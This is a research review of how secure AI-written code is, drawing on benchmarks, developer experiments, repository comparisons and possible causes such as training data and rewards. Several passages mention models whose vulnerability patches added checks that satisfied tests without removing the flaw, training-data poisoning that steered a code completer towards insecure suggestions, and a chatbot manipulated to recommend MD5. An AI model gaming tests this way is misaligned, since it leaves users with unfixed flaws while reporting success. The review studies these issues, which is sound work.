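### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

The improvement varies by type of weakness. Server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses, became less common in every family. Log injection stayed near the maximum in every family, generation and size, as it has in Veracode's test. HTTP response splitting, where line breaks let an attacker add to the headers a website sends to a visitor's browser, also stayed near the maximum. The main exception is GPT-5, which avoided response splitting in more than half of its working samples, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain.

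Models from different developers now vary widely in how often they produce cross-site scripting flaws. OpenAI's flagship no longer produces them in these tests, and Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax have reduced them sharply. The Qwen models still fail on nearly every working sample, and Moonshot's have got worse. These differences help in interpreting Veracode's low average of 18%. If GPT-6-Sol still fails most log injection tasks, as nearly every model does, it needs a pass rate of about 80% on cross-site scripting to reach 73% overall. A model that failed cross-site scripting tasks as often as Qwen's do could not score that high.

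Some weaknesses came back after a developer had almost eliminated them, or appeared for the first time in newer models:

- **Endless searches:** the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek are worse at preventing an attacker from tying up a program. For a search function, older models looked for the user's text as it stood. The newest ones treat it as a regular expression, a formula for matching text, and a few such formulas take an enormous time to check.
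- **Reading past the end:** GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never wrote code that read memory beyond the data it was meant to handle. OpenAI's newest models sometimes do.
- **Oversized numbers:** Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never let a calculation exceed the largest number the program could store. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate of this error among the newest models.
- **Running a visitor's text as code:** Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated this too, and Gemini 3.1 Pro brought it back.

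Several of these results come from only one or two tasks, but Santos de Moura and colleagues read the failing samples and found the same change in the search function across three developers, so it is unlikely to be an accident. A more capable model may choose a more general solution, which can give an attacker more to exploit.

The overall gap also depends on the language. C was the most vulnerable of the five languages for 27 of the 32 models, and it also improved the least for Google, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax. Veracode doesn't test C, and CWEval has no Java tasks, so each test leaves out the other's worst language.

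### "Smarter, but not safer"

In *Smarter, but Not Safer* (2026), Cannavale and colleagues had already used CWEval to compare four successive versions each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama, with 10 samples per task. Santos de Moura and colleagues, who adopted their measures and statistical approach, describe the results in some detail.

Those results are better than the title suggests. GPT's gap fell from 0.360 to 0.144, Claude's also narrowed significantly, and only Llama's did not. Still, no family closed its gap, and log injection and response splitting persisted, which supports the title. The later study confirmed both. It also found that the newest OpenAI models had become worse at writing code that reads only the memory it should, as the earlier study had found for proprietary models.

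The two studies disagree about whether open-weight models are improving. Cannavale and colleagues found that proprietary models improved while Llama, the only open-weight family they tested, did not. Llama was a poor representative, though, because all five open-weight families in the later study, by Santos de Moura and colleagues, narrowed their gaps. The proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro has a gap of 0.28, close to the 0.296 of the open-weight Llama 4 Scout. Among the weaknesses the later study examined, only the checking of signed tokens showed a clear difference between the two groups, with proprietary models improving and open-weight ones not.

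The later team left out Claude because Cannavale and colleagues had already covered it. As a result, the only evidence for the large gain between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 comes from Veracode's scanner, with no attack tests to confirm it.

### Tests built from real vulnerabilities

Most of the figures so far come from short functions that researchers wrote for a test. Studies that start from vulnerabilities found in real software have less encouraging results.

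The simplest such test measures whether a model can recognise safe code. Damie and colleagues took functions from public CVE records and asked 14 models to choose between the versions from before and after the fix, without mentioning security. Each model made 500 choices for C and C++ and 500 for Java. Guessing would pick the safe version half the time. In C and C++, Mistral Large 2512 picked it 48% of the time, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 86–87%, and GLM-5, the best, 88%.

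Newer models generally did better here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the safe C or C++ version 75% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 81% of the time. Asking the models to pick the more secure version added only two or three points on average. These scores may overstate how well the models recognize safe code. The fixes are public, so a model may have seen the corrected function during training. Fixes also often add a check, so a model could do well just by preferring the version that looks more careful.

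Models are also better at recognising safe code than at writing it. The 14 models chose the safe Java function 74% of the time on average, while only 30% of the Java answers in Veracode's test were safe. The tests cover different flaws, so the difference isn't a precise measure, but it suggests that models don't apply everything they have learned about security when they write code.

Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report found more direct evidence of this in July 2026. He gave 200 tasks to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). Checkmarx, which sells application security, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Some tasks came from CyberSecEval, Meta's benchmark of code snippets. The others came from SusVibes, where a model has to work within existing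 code, as a coding agent would, in an open-source project with a real historical vulnerability.

The models' answers worked 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. Between two thirds and three quarters of the working answers were insecure. In several cases that Kabanov checked, the model's planning notes included the right defence, but the code did not. Extra planning and review helped, but the best result was only 56%, and computing costs were four to five times as high.

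These tasks are evidently much harder than CWEval's. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its gap between working code and code that is also secure was 28 points on CWEval. In Kabanov's study it must have been at least 47 points, the difference between the lowest share of working answers and the highest share of safe ones. This may be partly because CyberSecEval's tasks are based on existing code that its detector flagged as insecure, and every SusVibes task has already led a human programmer to write insecure code.

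Kabanov's comparison over time is the strongest evidence for Veracode's view that security has lagged behind. When researchers ran CyberSecEval on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, the models solved 44% to 61% of the tasks. The share of working answers has since risen steeply, but security has not kept pace. The most capable model isn't necessarily the safest, since the model with the highest share of correct answers in one of the tests ranked last for security. Models also reproduced known vulnerabilities even when the details had been public before their training, so memorising the answers didn't help much.

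Fixing a vulnerability should be easier than avoiding one, because the developer already knows there is a problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet at 1Password, a company that makes password managers, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex vulnerabilities in real software. In some trials the models had a single attempt, in others they could use a checking tool and try again, and in others they explored freely. The researchers also varied the wording of the request and the accuracy of the information they supplied.

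Both models usually failed. They often blocked one route of attack but left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Sometimes they also changed how the program behaved. A fix had to meet a strict standard, closing every known route without accidentally changing anything else. Six difficult cases can't establish a general failure rate, but they show that a coding agent can miss a flaw even when its instructions are entirely about security, and that passing the tests is weak evidence that the flaw is gone.

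### How progress can be real and still look stalled

Veracode's flat average is compatible with the improvement that Santos de Moura and colleagues found, because the two results cover different groups of models and the starting point makes a large difference. OpenAI's big improvement came in August 2025, and Anthropic's came between October 2025 and October 2026. A comparison of OpenAI's models therefore shows a large improvement if it starts with GPT-4o but almost none if it starts with GPT-5. Veracode's average weights little-used models as heavily as leading ones, so an improvement by one developer moves it only slightly.

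A programmer's experience depends on the one or two models they use, and can be quite different from the average. On Veracode's test, the failure rate fell from 51% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 27% for Claude Opus 5.5, while the average across models fell only from 45% in the first report to 38% in the latest.

The choice of tasks also holds the average down. Half of Veracode's tasks test weaknesses that models already avoided more than 80% of the time, and the other half test two that most models hardly ever avoid. Pass rates of 85% and 14% on the two halves give an average of about 50%, which will stay near that level until models learn to avoid one of the harder weaknesses. CWEval covers 31 weaknesses, including some where every developer has made progress, so it can detect improvements that Veracode's test can't. Having seen CWEval's public tasks in training could explain some of the models'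 improvement but not much of the pattern, because a model that had memorised the safe answers would also avoid log injection.

Even within one set of results, how much models have improved depends on the measure. Out of every 100 attempts on CWEval, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote about 38 functions that worked and were secure, 31 that worked but were insecure, and 31 that didn't work. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers are 66, 28 and 6. The insecure share of working code fell from about 45% to 30%, but users still get almost as many insecure functions per request as before. Most of the gain came from a drop in broken functions, which users would probably have noticed and thrown away, rather than in insecure ones, which go unnoticed.

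The insecure share of working code is probably the most useful of these numbers for a user choosing a model, and it is falling for most leading developers. The number of insecure functions that people put into use matters more for society as a whole, and it also depends on how much code AI writes. Coding agents' share of new pull requests on GitHub more than doubled between March and September 2026. If reviewers caught the same proportion of flaws throughout, even halving a model's failure rate over those six months would not have offset the increase.

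## Is software written with AI less secure than software written by people?

Most benchmarks measure how often a model's working code contains security flaws, but they don't give the same tasks to programmers, so they can't show whether the model's code is less secure than theirs. They also test the model alone, although in practice a person writes the request and may edit or reject the code.

Experiments that give the same task to programmers with and without an AI tool have found no consistent difference in security. Other researchers compare changes to public projects that are marked as involving AI with changes that aren't, or trace flaws in released software back to the person or tool that wrote the code. AI looks worse in the comparisons of public projects, often by a factor of about two, but these comparisons can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of who uses it and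 for what.

### Experiments with programmers

The best-known experiment is also one of the oldest. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people short programming tasks that each offered an easy way to go wrong on security. Two thirds were undergraduates, and 15% wrote code professionally. At random, 33 of them got access to Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's present coding agent, while the other 14 worked without AI. Everyone could search the web. On four of the five tasks that the researchers analysed, a smaller share of the AI group wrote secure code:

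| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write out a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The AI group did better on security in the C task, but none of its secure answers fully solved the problem. Some participants only printed the number or left out the commas, which gave them fewer chances to make a mistake.

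The control group had only 14 people, so even these large differences could be due to chance. When Perry and colleagues combined the five tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, access to the AI cut the odds of a secure answer by about 47%. That result narrowly misses the usual standard for ruling out chance (p = 0.056, against a threshold of 0.05). No single task met the standard after the researchers corrected for running several tests.

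The paper's claim of a significant difference rests on simpler tests of single tasks and mistakes, and one of these tests looks doubtful. In the paper's text, 36% of database answers written with AI were open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those written without it, but a table in the same paper gives the second figure as 21%. That would mean three people without AI made the mistake instead of one, in which case the difference could easily be due to chance.

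On every task, the AI group also rated its answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. People who wrote insecure code trusted the AI more than those who wrote secure code did. On the file task, their trust ratings averaged 4.0 and 1.5, respectively.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found that AI assistance had hardly any effect on security. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, and half of the students had autocomplete from a smaller Codex model. Three of the researchers then read all the code together without knowing which group it came from. The AI group had 2.21 severe flaws per function that compiled and the control group had 2.09, a difference of 6%. Per line of code, the AI group had slightly fewer flaws. The researchers could rule out an increase of more than 10% in severe flaws per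 line, at least for code that compiled. However, 105 students had signed up, and those who dropped out may have differed between the groups.

The researchers also traced each flaw in the AI group's code to its origin. The students had typed 60% of the lines themselves, and those lines contained 63% of the flaws, so the students and the model introduced flaws at about the same rate. The students without AI left about two severe flaws per function, so there was little room for AI to make the code less secure.

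Other results in C are similar. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their C task. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Asare and colleagues with 25 people, in which Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems. The evidence of harm from that period comes mostly from Python and JavaScript.

In a later and much larger experiment, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired 159 developers, more than half of them freelancers, to build a small Python web application with user accounts. One group used the free version of Google's Gemini, another the paid version, and a third worked without AI. Two researchers checked each submission for five common weaknesses, including SQL injection and badly stored passwords. They found no significant difference between the groups.

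The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but Gemini could still have a small one in either direction. Jost and colleagues excluded seven members of the control group who reported using AI against instructions, but others may have used it without reporting it. All but one of the 159 participants said they commonly used AI tools, so the control group mostly shows how AI users perform without them.

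*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* has similar findings. In this 2026 experiment, 44 professional developers completed tasks both with and without Copilot. They wrote more working code with Copilot, especially on the harder tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure program in either condition. The number of fully secure programs therefore can't show whether Copilot made security better or worse.

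Participants in all of these recent experiments, and in Perry's, knew that security mattered, and Jost and colleagues told theirs to pay attention to it. The results are therefore a poor guide to people who give security no thought, who depend most on a secure default.

Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at Georgia Tech, says in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that a year earlier most developers used AI for autocomplete, but people now build entire projects with it and ship code they have barely read. Current models write safer code than Codex did, which should reduce the harm that Perry and colleagues found. That harm could grow again if people read less of the code, and an experiment in which people type most of the code themselves can't measure this effect.

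### Experience and over-reliance

The one thing Jost and colleagues found to improve security was programming experience, and Gemini could not make up for a lack of it. In Perry's experiment, 87% of the secure answers from the AI group differed substantially from anything the model had suggested.

Novices are less likely to check code for security flaws. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure by design?*, describe how less experienced programmers tend to judge code by whether it works. They skip security checks because they don't know what to look for, or that there is anything to look for. Each program that runs also makes them more confident in their skills and less inclined to test the next one or ask a colleague to read it.

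According to Glas and colleagues, experienced developers interviewed by Klemmer and colleagues were highly confident that they could catch mistakes in AI output, but they were worse at identifying risks than they believed. *Insecure by design?* is a briefing paper based on other people's research, so it explains how over-reliance could make software less secure but does not measure the effect.

Warning people about insecure advice from an AI may not be enough to stop them from following it. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend MD5, a broken method for protecting passwords. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the participants' reliance on the chatbot's advice.

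Novices had bad habits before AI. Glas and colleagues compare accepting AI code with copying answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. Perry and colleagues cite a study of Android apps in which 15.4% contained code copied from that site, and 97.9% of those had vulnerabilities. A novice who switches from copying Stack Overflow answers to asking a model may well end up with safer code.

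Without AI, many vibe coders would have written no program at all, and would have used a spreadsheet or bought a finished product instead. An experiment that gives the same task to two groups of programmers can't account for this, because everyone in it can program.

### Comparisons in public projects

The most alarming comparisons come from public code. One widely repeated figure is that AI-written code contains 2.74 times as many security flaws as human code. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, published the figure in its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* in December 2025. It compared 320 pull requests that people had written with AI to 150 that it classed as human-only.

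ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* reports 10.83 issues of all types per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one, or 1.7 times as many. For security issues alone, TechIntelPro reports 1.5 to 2 times as many. Pixee's *The 2.74× Problem*, a post on a security vendor's blog, has a headline that presents 2.74 as the increase in security flaws generally. It is probably the highest ratio for any one type of security flaw, which would make it compatible with the other figures.

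Pixee also writes that AI code has 68% more issues "per unit of code". That figure comes from dividing 10.83 by 6.45, which are both counts of issues per pull request, and pull requests vary widely in length. GitHub's data show that agents' pull requests are more likely than others to change several files. If the AI pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample were 70% longer, their length could explain the whole difference. Dividing by the number of pull requests doesn't correct for their size, although IT Brief UK describes CodeRabbit's rates as normalised.

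Some of the 150 "human-only" pull requests probably contain AI code. A tag on a pull request may name an AI tool as co-author, but nothing in the request can prove that the programmer did not use one. CodeRabbit also used its own classification to count issues, and reviewers may have caught many of them before the code went into use.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys, reports a similar ratio. Programmers sometimes leave these secrets in their code by mistake and publish them in a commit, a saved set of changes. According to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*, GitGuardian found leaked secrets in 3.2% of public GitHub commits co-authored by Claude Code in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

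The 1.5% is thus an average over everyone, including Claude Code's users. Excluding Claude Code's commits would barely change it. Even if Claude Code had co-authored 4% of all commits, the rate for the rest would be about 1.4%. The rest also includes commits from other AI tools and from people who removed the tag, which matters more.

It is also unclear what GitGuardian counted. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.6 million new secrets, and the full report gives a total of 1.94 billion commits. Dividing secrets by commits gives 1.48%, so the baseline may be secrets per hundred commits, in which case a commit that leaks ten keys counts ten times.

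The kind of project could explain part of the difference. A program that connects to an AI service needs a key for it, and leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81% in 2025. People who build such programs are presumably more likely than average to use Claude Code. Newcomers may also be over-represented among its users, since the number of active developers on public GitHub grew by a third that year. To isolate the effect of the tool, researchers would have to compare commits of similar size and purpose by equally experienced people.

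Both comparisons identify AI-written code by the marks that AI tools leave, which could bias the results in either direction. When a careful programmer rewrites a model's answer and commits it under their own name, the code counts as human-written. Someone who lets an agent do everything is more likely to leave the tag in place. These two patterns make the AI group look worse than AI use is overall. But if the human group contains a lot of careless, unmarked AI code, the true difference is larger than the measured one.

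A flaw found after an AI commit may have been there already. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) accounts for this by scanning code before and after each AI commit in more than 6,000 projects. This shows which flaws each commit added or removed, but the method still relies on visible tags to identify AI commits, and it needs a matching set of human commits for comparison.

*Between the Commits* (2026) points out that research on committed code also misses every error that someone fixed before committing the change. The results therefore describe the tool and its user together, which is an advantage for judging the software that people end up running but a drawback for judging what the tool does by default.

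Flaws are much less common in ordinary AI-written code than in benchmarks, because benchmarks consist of risky tasks. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files on GitHub that programmers had attributed to AI. Detectable weaknesses were most common in Python, where they appeared in 12.1% of files. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports 56 vulnerabilities in 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from developers' real conversations with GPT models, or about one for every 41 pieces. These low rates don't settle the comparison with human code either, because human code from ordinary projects would also look better than human code written for a security test.

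### Flaws in released software

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts with published vulnerabilities. For each one, it looks for the commit that fixed the flaw, then searches the project's history for the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines. If that earlier commit has a trace of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address, a language model checks whether the commit caused the vulnerability. The check is necessary because the history search sometimes finds the wrong commit, such as one that only changed the code's layout.

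The radar attributed to AI tools 6 vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The March figure had been reached by the 20th, so it covers less than three weeks. The latest count, to 24 March, is 78 vulnerabilities since May 2025, 43 of them high or critical in severity.

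Those 78 are less than 0.2% of the 46,831 advisories. Zhao, who works on the radar, rejects the conclusion that AI code is remarkably safe. He told The Register that the count is a lower bound and that it is low because of what the radar can't detect. Only 24% of the advisories come with a fix that the radar can trace, and many AI-written commits carry no tag. Vulnerabilities also often go unnoticed for years, so many of those disclosed in 2025 and 2026 must be in code that people wrote before these tools were common.

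Zhao estimates that the real number is 5 to 10 times higher, or 370 to 740 cases when the count was 74. His example is OpenClaw, a project with more than 300 advisories that appears to be largely vibe-coded. Most of its AI traces are gone, and the radar could confirm only about 20 cases. A multiplier based on projects like this may be too high for projects where AI wrote little of the code. Zhao's estimate is an informed guess, and nobody has checked it against advisories whose authorship is known.

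The rise from 6 to 35 doesn't show that AI code became more dangerous either. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35, and its use was growing very fast. By one analyst's count in The Register, it had added 30.7 billion lines to public projects in the preceding 90 days. It is also easy to detect, and Zhao says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that Claude Code and Copilot dominate the count partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

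Later counts will be even harder to interpret because AI has also become good at finding vulnerabilities. The research group Epoch AI counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model had been about 500. The jump is probably due more to searching than to new mistakes, but a tracker that starts from published vulnerabilities would still record it.

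Researchers can search for flaws themselves instead of relying on published vulnerabilities. Deng, Fan and Meng did this most thoroughly in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). They collected 9,041 open-source applications made with Claude Code or Lovable, a platform that builds applications from descriptions. AI had written the first commit of each application, at least 90% of its commits and at least 90% of its lines. They then randomly selected 200 of the 984 web applications that were online.

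AI agents audited each application four times, using two models and two sets of security instructions. This produced 11,150 reports, and merging duplicates left 2,125 candidates. Another agent discarded those it could not show to be exploitable, leaving 1,287. Two of the researchers then examined each of these and kept a flaw only if both judged that an attacker could use it, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities.

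Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and about two thirds of the vulnerabilities were high or critical in severity. The most common problem was broken access control, where the program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see or change something. It affected 64% of the applications, including a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large amount of customer information. To test whether they had missed anything, Deng and colleagues asked two outside researchers to review 20 of the applications independently, who found nothing new.

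This is good evidence that vibe-coded applications are often insecure. It can't show that they are less secure than applications written by people, because Deng and colleagues did not run the same audit on any of those. They cite data from OWASP, a software security foundation, in which only 3.74% of applications had broken access control, but they warn against a direct comparison because OWASP's data cover different software and come from different methods. Four AI audits followed by an attempted attack would probably find plenty of flaws in small websites built by human amateurs too. If they found flaws in 85% of those websites, the 91% would be little evidence that AI makes software less secure.

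### More code and more flaws

People who ask whether AI makes software less secure may mean the flaw rate (the number of flaws per function, line or commit) or the flaw volume (the number of flaws in all deployed software). The volume is the rate multiplied by the amount of code, so it can rise while the rate falls.

The experiment by Sandoval and colleagues shows the difference well. They report a small effect because the two groups had nearly the same rate. But the students with AI finished 204 functions that compiled and the students without it finished 139, so the AI group handed in 451 severe flaws against 290. GitGuardian's data show the same effect across a whole platform, as does a report that CodeRabbit cites on incidents, meaning failures in running software:

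| Comparison | Amount of code | Flaw rate | Flaw volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues, students with AI against students without | +47% (functions) | +6% | +56% |
| GitGuardian, 2025 against 2024 | +43% (commits) | −6% | +34% |
| Report cited by CodeRabbit, year on year | +20% (pull requests per author) | +23.5% | +48% |

Only the students' row compares people with and without AI. The other two rows compare one year with the next, and much else changed in between. Surprisingly, GitGuardian's row shows that the number of secrets per commit across public GitHub fell slightly in a year when AI use spread quickly and Claude Code's commits leaked secrets at twice the average rate. The total number of leaked secrets still rose by a third because there were many more commits.

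A team that ships 50% more code needs a flaw rate one third lower to keep the total number of flaws constant. Reviewers may also miss flaws they used to catch when the same people have twice as much code to read.

Measuring flaws per line can also make long code look safer than it is. If a model writes 100 lines where a person would write 50, and both versions contain the same flaw, the model's code has half the flaw rate but is just as vulnerable. In the sample that Deng and colleagues audited, applications of up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, while those above 20,000 lines had only 0.22. Yet the large applications averaged 12.4 vulnerabilities each, and the small ones 2.1. People whose data is in an application should care about the number of vulnerabilities per application, because an attacker needs only one way in.

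The total number of flaws also depends on software that would not otherwise exist. Deng and colleagues cite Lovable's figure of more than 100,000 new applications a day as of early 2026. If one in a hundred went online, and they resembled the audited sample, that would add about 900 vulnerable applications a day. Many would have few users and hold nothing worth stealing, and some would be useful enough to justify the risk, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of harm.

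Similar flaws in many programs can be more dangerous than the same number of unrelated flaws. Zhao points out in *Bad Vibes* that millions of developers use the same few models, which tend to repeat their mistakes. An attacker who finds one such mistake can search thousands of projects for it. Human programmers also copy each other's errors, but a popular model can write the same faulty login page for people who have never seen each other's code.

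## Why do models leave out security measures unless they are asked?

When a popular model makes the same mistake for thousands of users, the resulting flaws share a cause that someone may be able to remove. Researchers have proposed several causes, which can operate together. Most developers don't publish their training data or the rewards they use in training, so outsiders have to infer the causes from how models behave. The evidence suggests that leading models can usually write the safer version of the code but don't reliably do so when the request is about something else.

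### Insecure code in the training data

A model first learns to program by predicting the next piece of text in huge collections of code, much of it from public projects. If programmers usually write messages to a log unchanged, the model learns to do the same. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) blames training data for flaws in the encryption functions that models write in Python. These functions often contain the secret key and use ECB, a mode that encrypts identical blocks of text identically and so leaves patterns visible.

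Old code also stays public long after the advice has changed. Damie and colleagues note that public projects may contain flawed versions that developers later fixed. Kharma and colleagues found that models frequently default to outdated practices, according to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026).

If training data is the cause, models that learned from similar code should make similar mistakes, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues. Models do make similar mistakes, most clearly in log injection, which nearly every model gets wrong. But this is weak evidence that training data is the cause, because developers also train their models towards similar goals and researchers give them the same prompts.

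Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, use training data to explain a flaw in C. They gave 500 prompts to seven models and found flaws in 67% of the answers about reserving memory. All seven models wrote lines like this one, which reserves space for `n` whole numbers:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes. If `n` is 1,073,741,825, the program needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, but 32-bit arithmetic only goes up to 4,294,967,295 and then starts again from zero. The result is 4, so the program reserves room for one number and then writes more than a billion. Blain and Noiseux say that C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks a check for this, but they give no count. They founded the company whose tool found the flaws. The tool assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but most current computers would do this calculation in 64 bits and get the right answer.

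For *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran the analyser Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from public GitHub code. It flagged 6,965, about 6%, though Bandit misses many flaws. Most functions do nothing risky, so 6% across all functions could still be consistent with failure rates of 30% or more. A more relevant figure would be the share of insecure code among functions that do something risky, such as querying a database.

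Xia and Alalfi then trained two copies of a small model, one on all the functions and the other on only those that Bandit had not flagged. When asked for a function that looks up a user in a database, the first model inserted the username straight into the query, which allows SQL injection. The second kept the username separate from the query. However, neither function worked without repairs, and most answers to the five test prompts were too broken to judge. The researchers call the evidence weak.

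Deliberate tampering with training data gives clearer evidence that the data can change what a model writes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes research in which a handful of crafted files in the training data steered a code completer towards insecure suggestions. It is still unclear how many flaws in models that haven't been sabotaged come from bad code in their training data. In *Bridging Generation and Training*, He (2026) reviewed 114 papers and found 12 recurring links between faults in training data and faults in generated code, but says controlled tests of cause and effect are still needed.

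Some evidence suggests that models are not simply imitating insecure code. *SoK* (2025) reports an experiment in which models that saw a vulnerable function in their prompt did not tend to reproduce its flaw, and models that saw the corrected version did no better. However, one example in a prompt is a much weaker influence than years of public code.

### Rewards for code that works

Public code also contains plenty of safe functions, and models have read security advice as well. Bad examples alone therefore don't explain why a model picks the unsafe version. The training goal might. After the text-prediction stage, developers can let a model write programs and reward it for those that pass tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot study, adds a second term to this reward:

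```
R = α · R_func + β · R_sec
```

R_func measures how well the program works, R_sec depends on what Bandit finds in it, and α and β set their weights. Training on functional tests alone amounts to setting β to zero, so a logging function that lets attackers forge entries gets the same reward as a safe one.

Such a reward can even penalise safer code. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticised its own draft and switched to a more secure encryption mode. The new version failed the functional test, which expected the old mode. A model trained on tests like this would learn to keep the less secure mode.

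If rewards are the cause, models should improve faster at writing working code than at writing safe code. Kabanov's comparison with the models of 2023 fits this prediction. But Santos de Moura and colleagues found that, on CWEval, the share of code from OpenAI's models that both worked and was secure rose several times as much as the share that worked.

Extra training in coding should also do little for security, and here too the evidence is mixed. Damie and colleagues had 14 models choose between a vulnerable function and its corrected version, and both coding models finished in the bottom four. One of them, Mistral's Codestral, chose the safe C or C++ function 68% of the time, but only 61% when the prompt asked for the more secure one. It still beat Mistral's larger general-purpose model. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder was clearly the least secure Qwen flagship on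 six of 16 weaknesses, whereas Moonshot's coding model narrowed its family's gap. These models also differ in size and training data, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of the reward.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which hints at what their training emphasised. *SecPI* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to put "Welcome" and a username on a web page. The model reasoned only about making this work, and its code would have run any script a visitor entered as a username. When the prompt asked for secure code, the model reasoned about security but still missed this danger.

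### What the request leaves out

An experienced programmer who builds a login page will protect the passwords even if the client doesn't ask. A model has to work out which unstated requirements like this one apply. If models leave out security measures mainly because the request doesn't mention security, then mentioning it should fix much of the problem.

In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, coding tasks in C++, Java and Python. On average, 21.8% of the answers were safe when the prompt didn't mention security. That rose to 84.3% when the prompt asked for secure code, and to 95.4% when it also named the weaknesses likely to arise in the task.

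The 21.8% overstates how bad the defaults are, because some of the tasks call for unsafe code. One task is to copy a long string into a space for ten characters with `strcpy`, a C function that doesn't check whether the string fits, so a model that writes the flaw is following instructions. Xu and colleagues also had a small AI model judge the answers without running the code.

Other experiments found smaller effects. On CWEval, Xu and colleagues gave six open-weight models ten attempts per task. The models produced at least one working and secure answer for 50% of the tasks without a security instruction and for 62% with one. Blain and Noiseux found that a security instruction reduced the share of vulnerable answers only from 64.8% to 60.8%. It made almost no difference for code that reserves memory, so leaving security out of the request evidently matters more for some flaws than for others.

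The kind of hint also matters. With open-weight models, Xu and colleagues got 91% safe answers when they named relevant weaknesses and 44% when they named random ones. So the models could often write the defence when told which danger to address, but a general request for security left them to identify the danger.

### Having the knowledge and using it

A model that had never learned about log injection could not prevent it, however well someone phrased the request. To test whether models lack such knowledge, Patir and colleagues turned 456 secure-coding rules into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The four systems averaged between 86% and 97% correct, depending on the set of rules. The systems did worst on questions about why breaking a rule in C or C++ causes a vulnerability.

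The same systems were much worse at writing code that both worked and was secure. On CWEval, their average was 47.9 points below their quiz scores, and on BaxBench's web applications it was 72.9 points below. These gaps exaggerate the problem, because models can earn quiz points by guessing and lose coding points when their code fails for reasons unrelated to security. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini got only 53% of its BaxBench applications to work. Of its working functions on CWEval, 71% were secure, which is a fairer figure to compare with its quiz scores.

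A model can also apply the right rule in the wrong way. Patir and colleagues describe a function that puts a user's text into a website's response headers. The model's code checked the text before using it, as the rules recommend, but only for invalid characters. Line breaks are valid characters, so the code was still vulnerable to response splitting. In another task, the same model wrote code that put a user's input on a web page with no protection.

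The choices in the test by Damie and colleagues can be subtle, and in one pair the two functions differ only in a check that an address points to something. The researchers argue that a model that can't pick out the safer version is unlikely to write it. Mentioning security barely raised the scores in this test, but it can help much more when models write code. Models may therefore apply their knowledge more readily when they can compare both versions.

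Blain and Noiseux tested recognition more directly by giving models their own flawed code and asking for a security review. The models identified 70 of 89 samples as vulnerable, but the experiment included no safe code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have got a perfect score. Xu and colleagues found this kind of over-flagging when they tried GPT-5.5 as a judge. It flagged 365 of 400 insecure answers, but also 305 of 400 answers that the benchmark labels safe.

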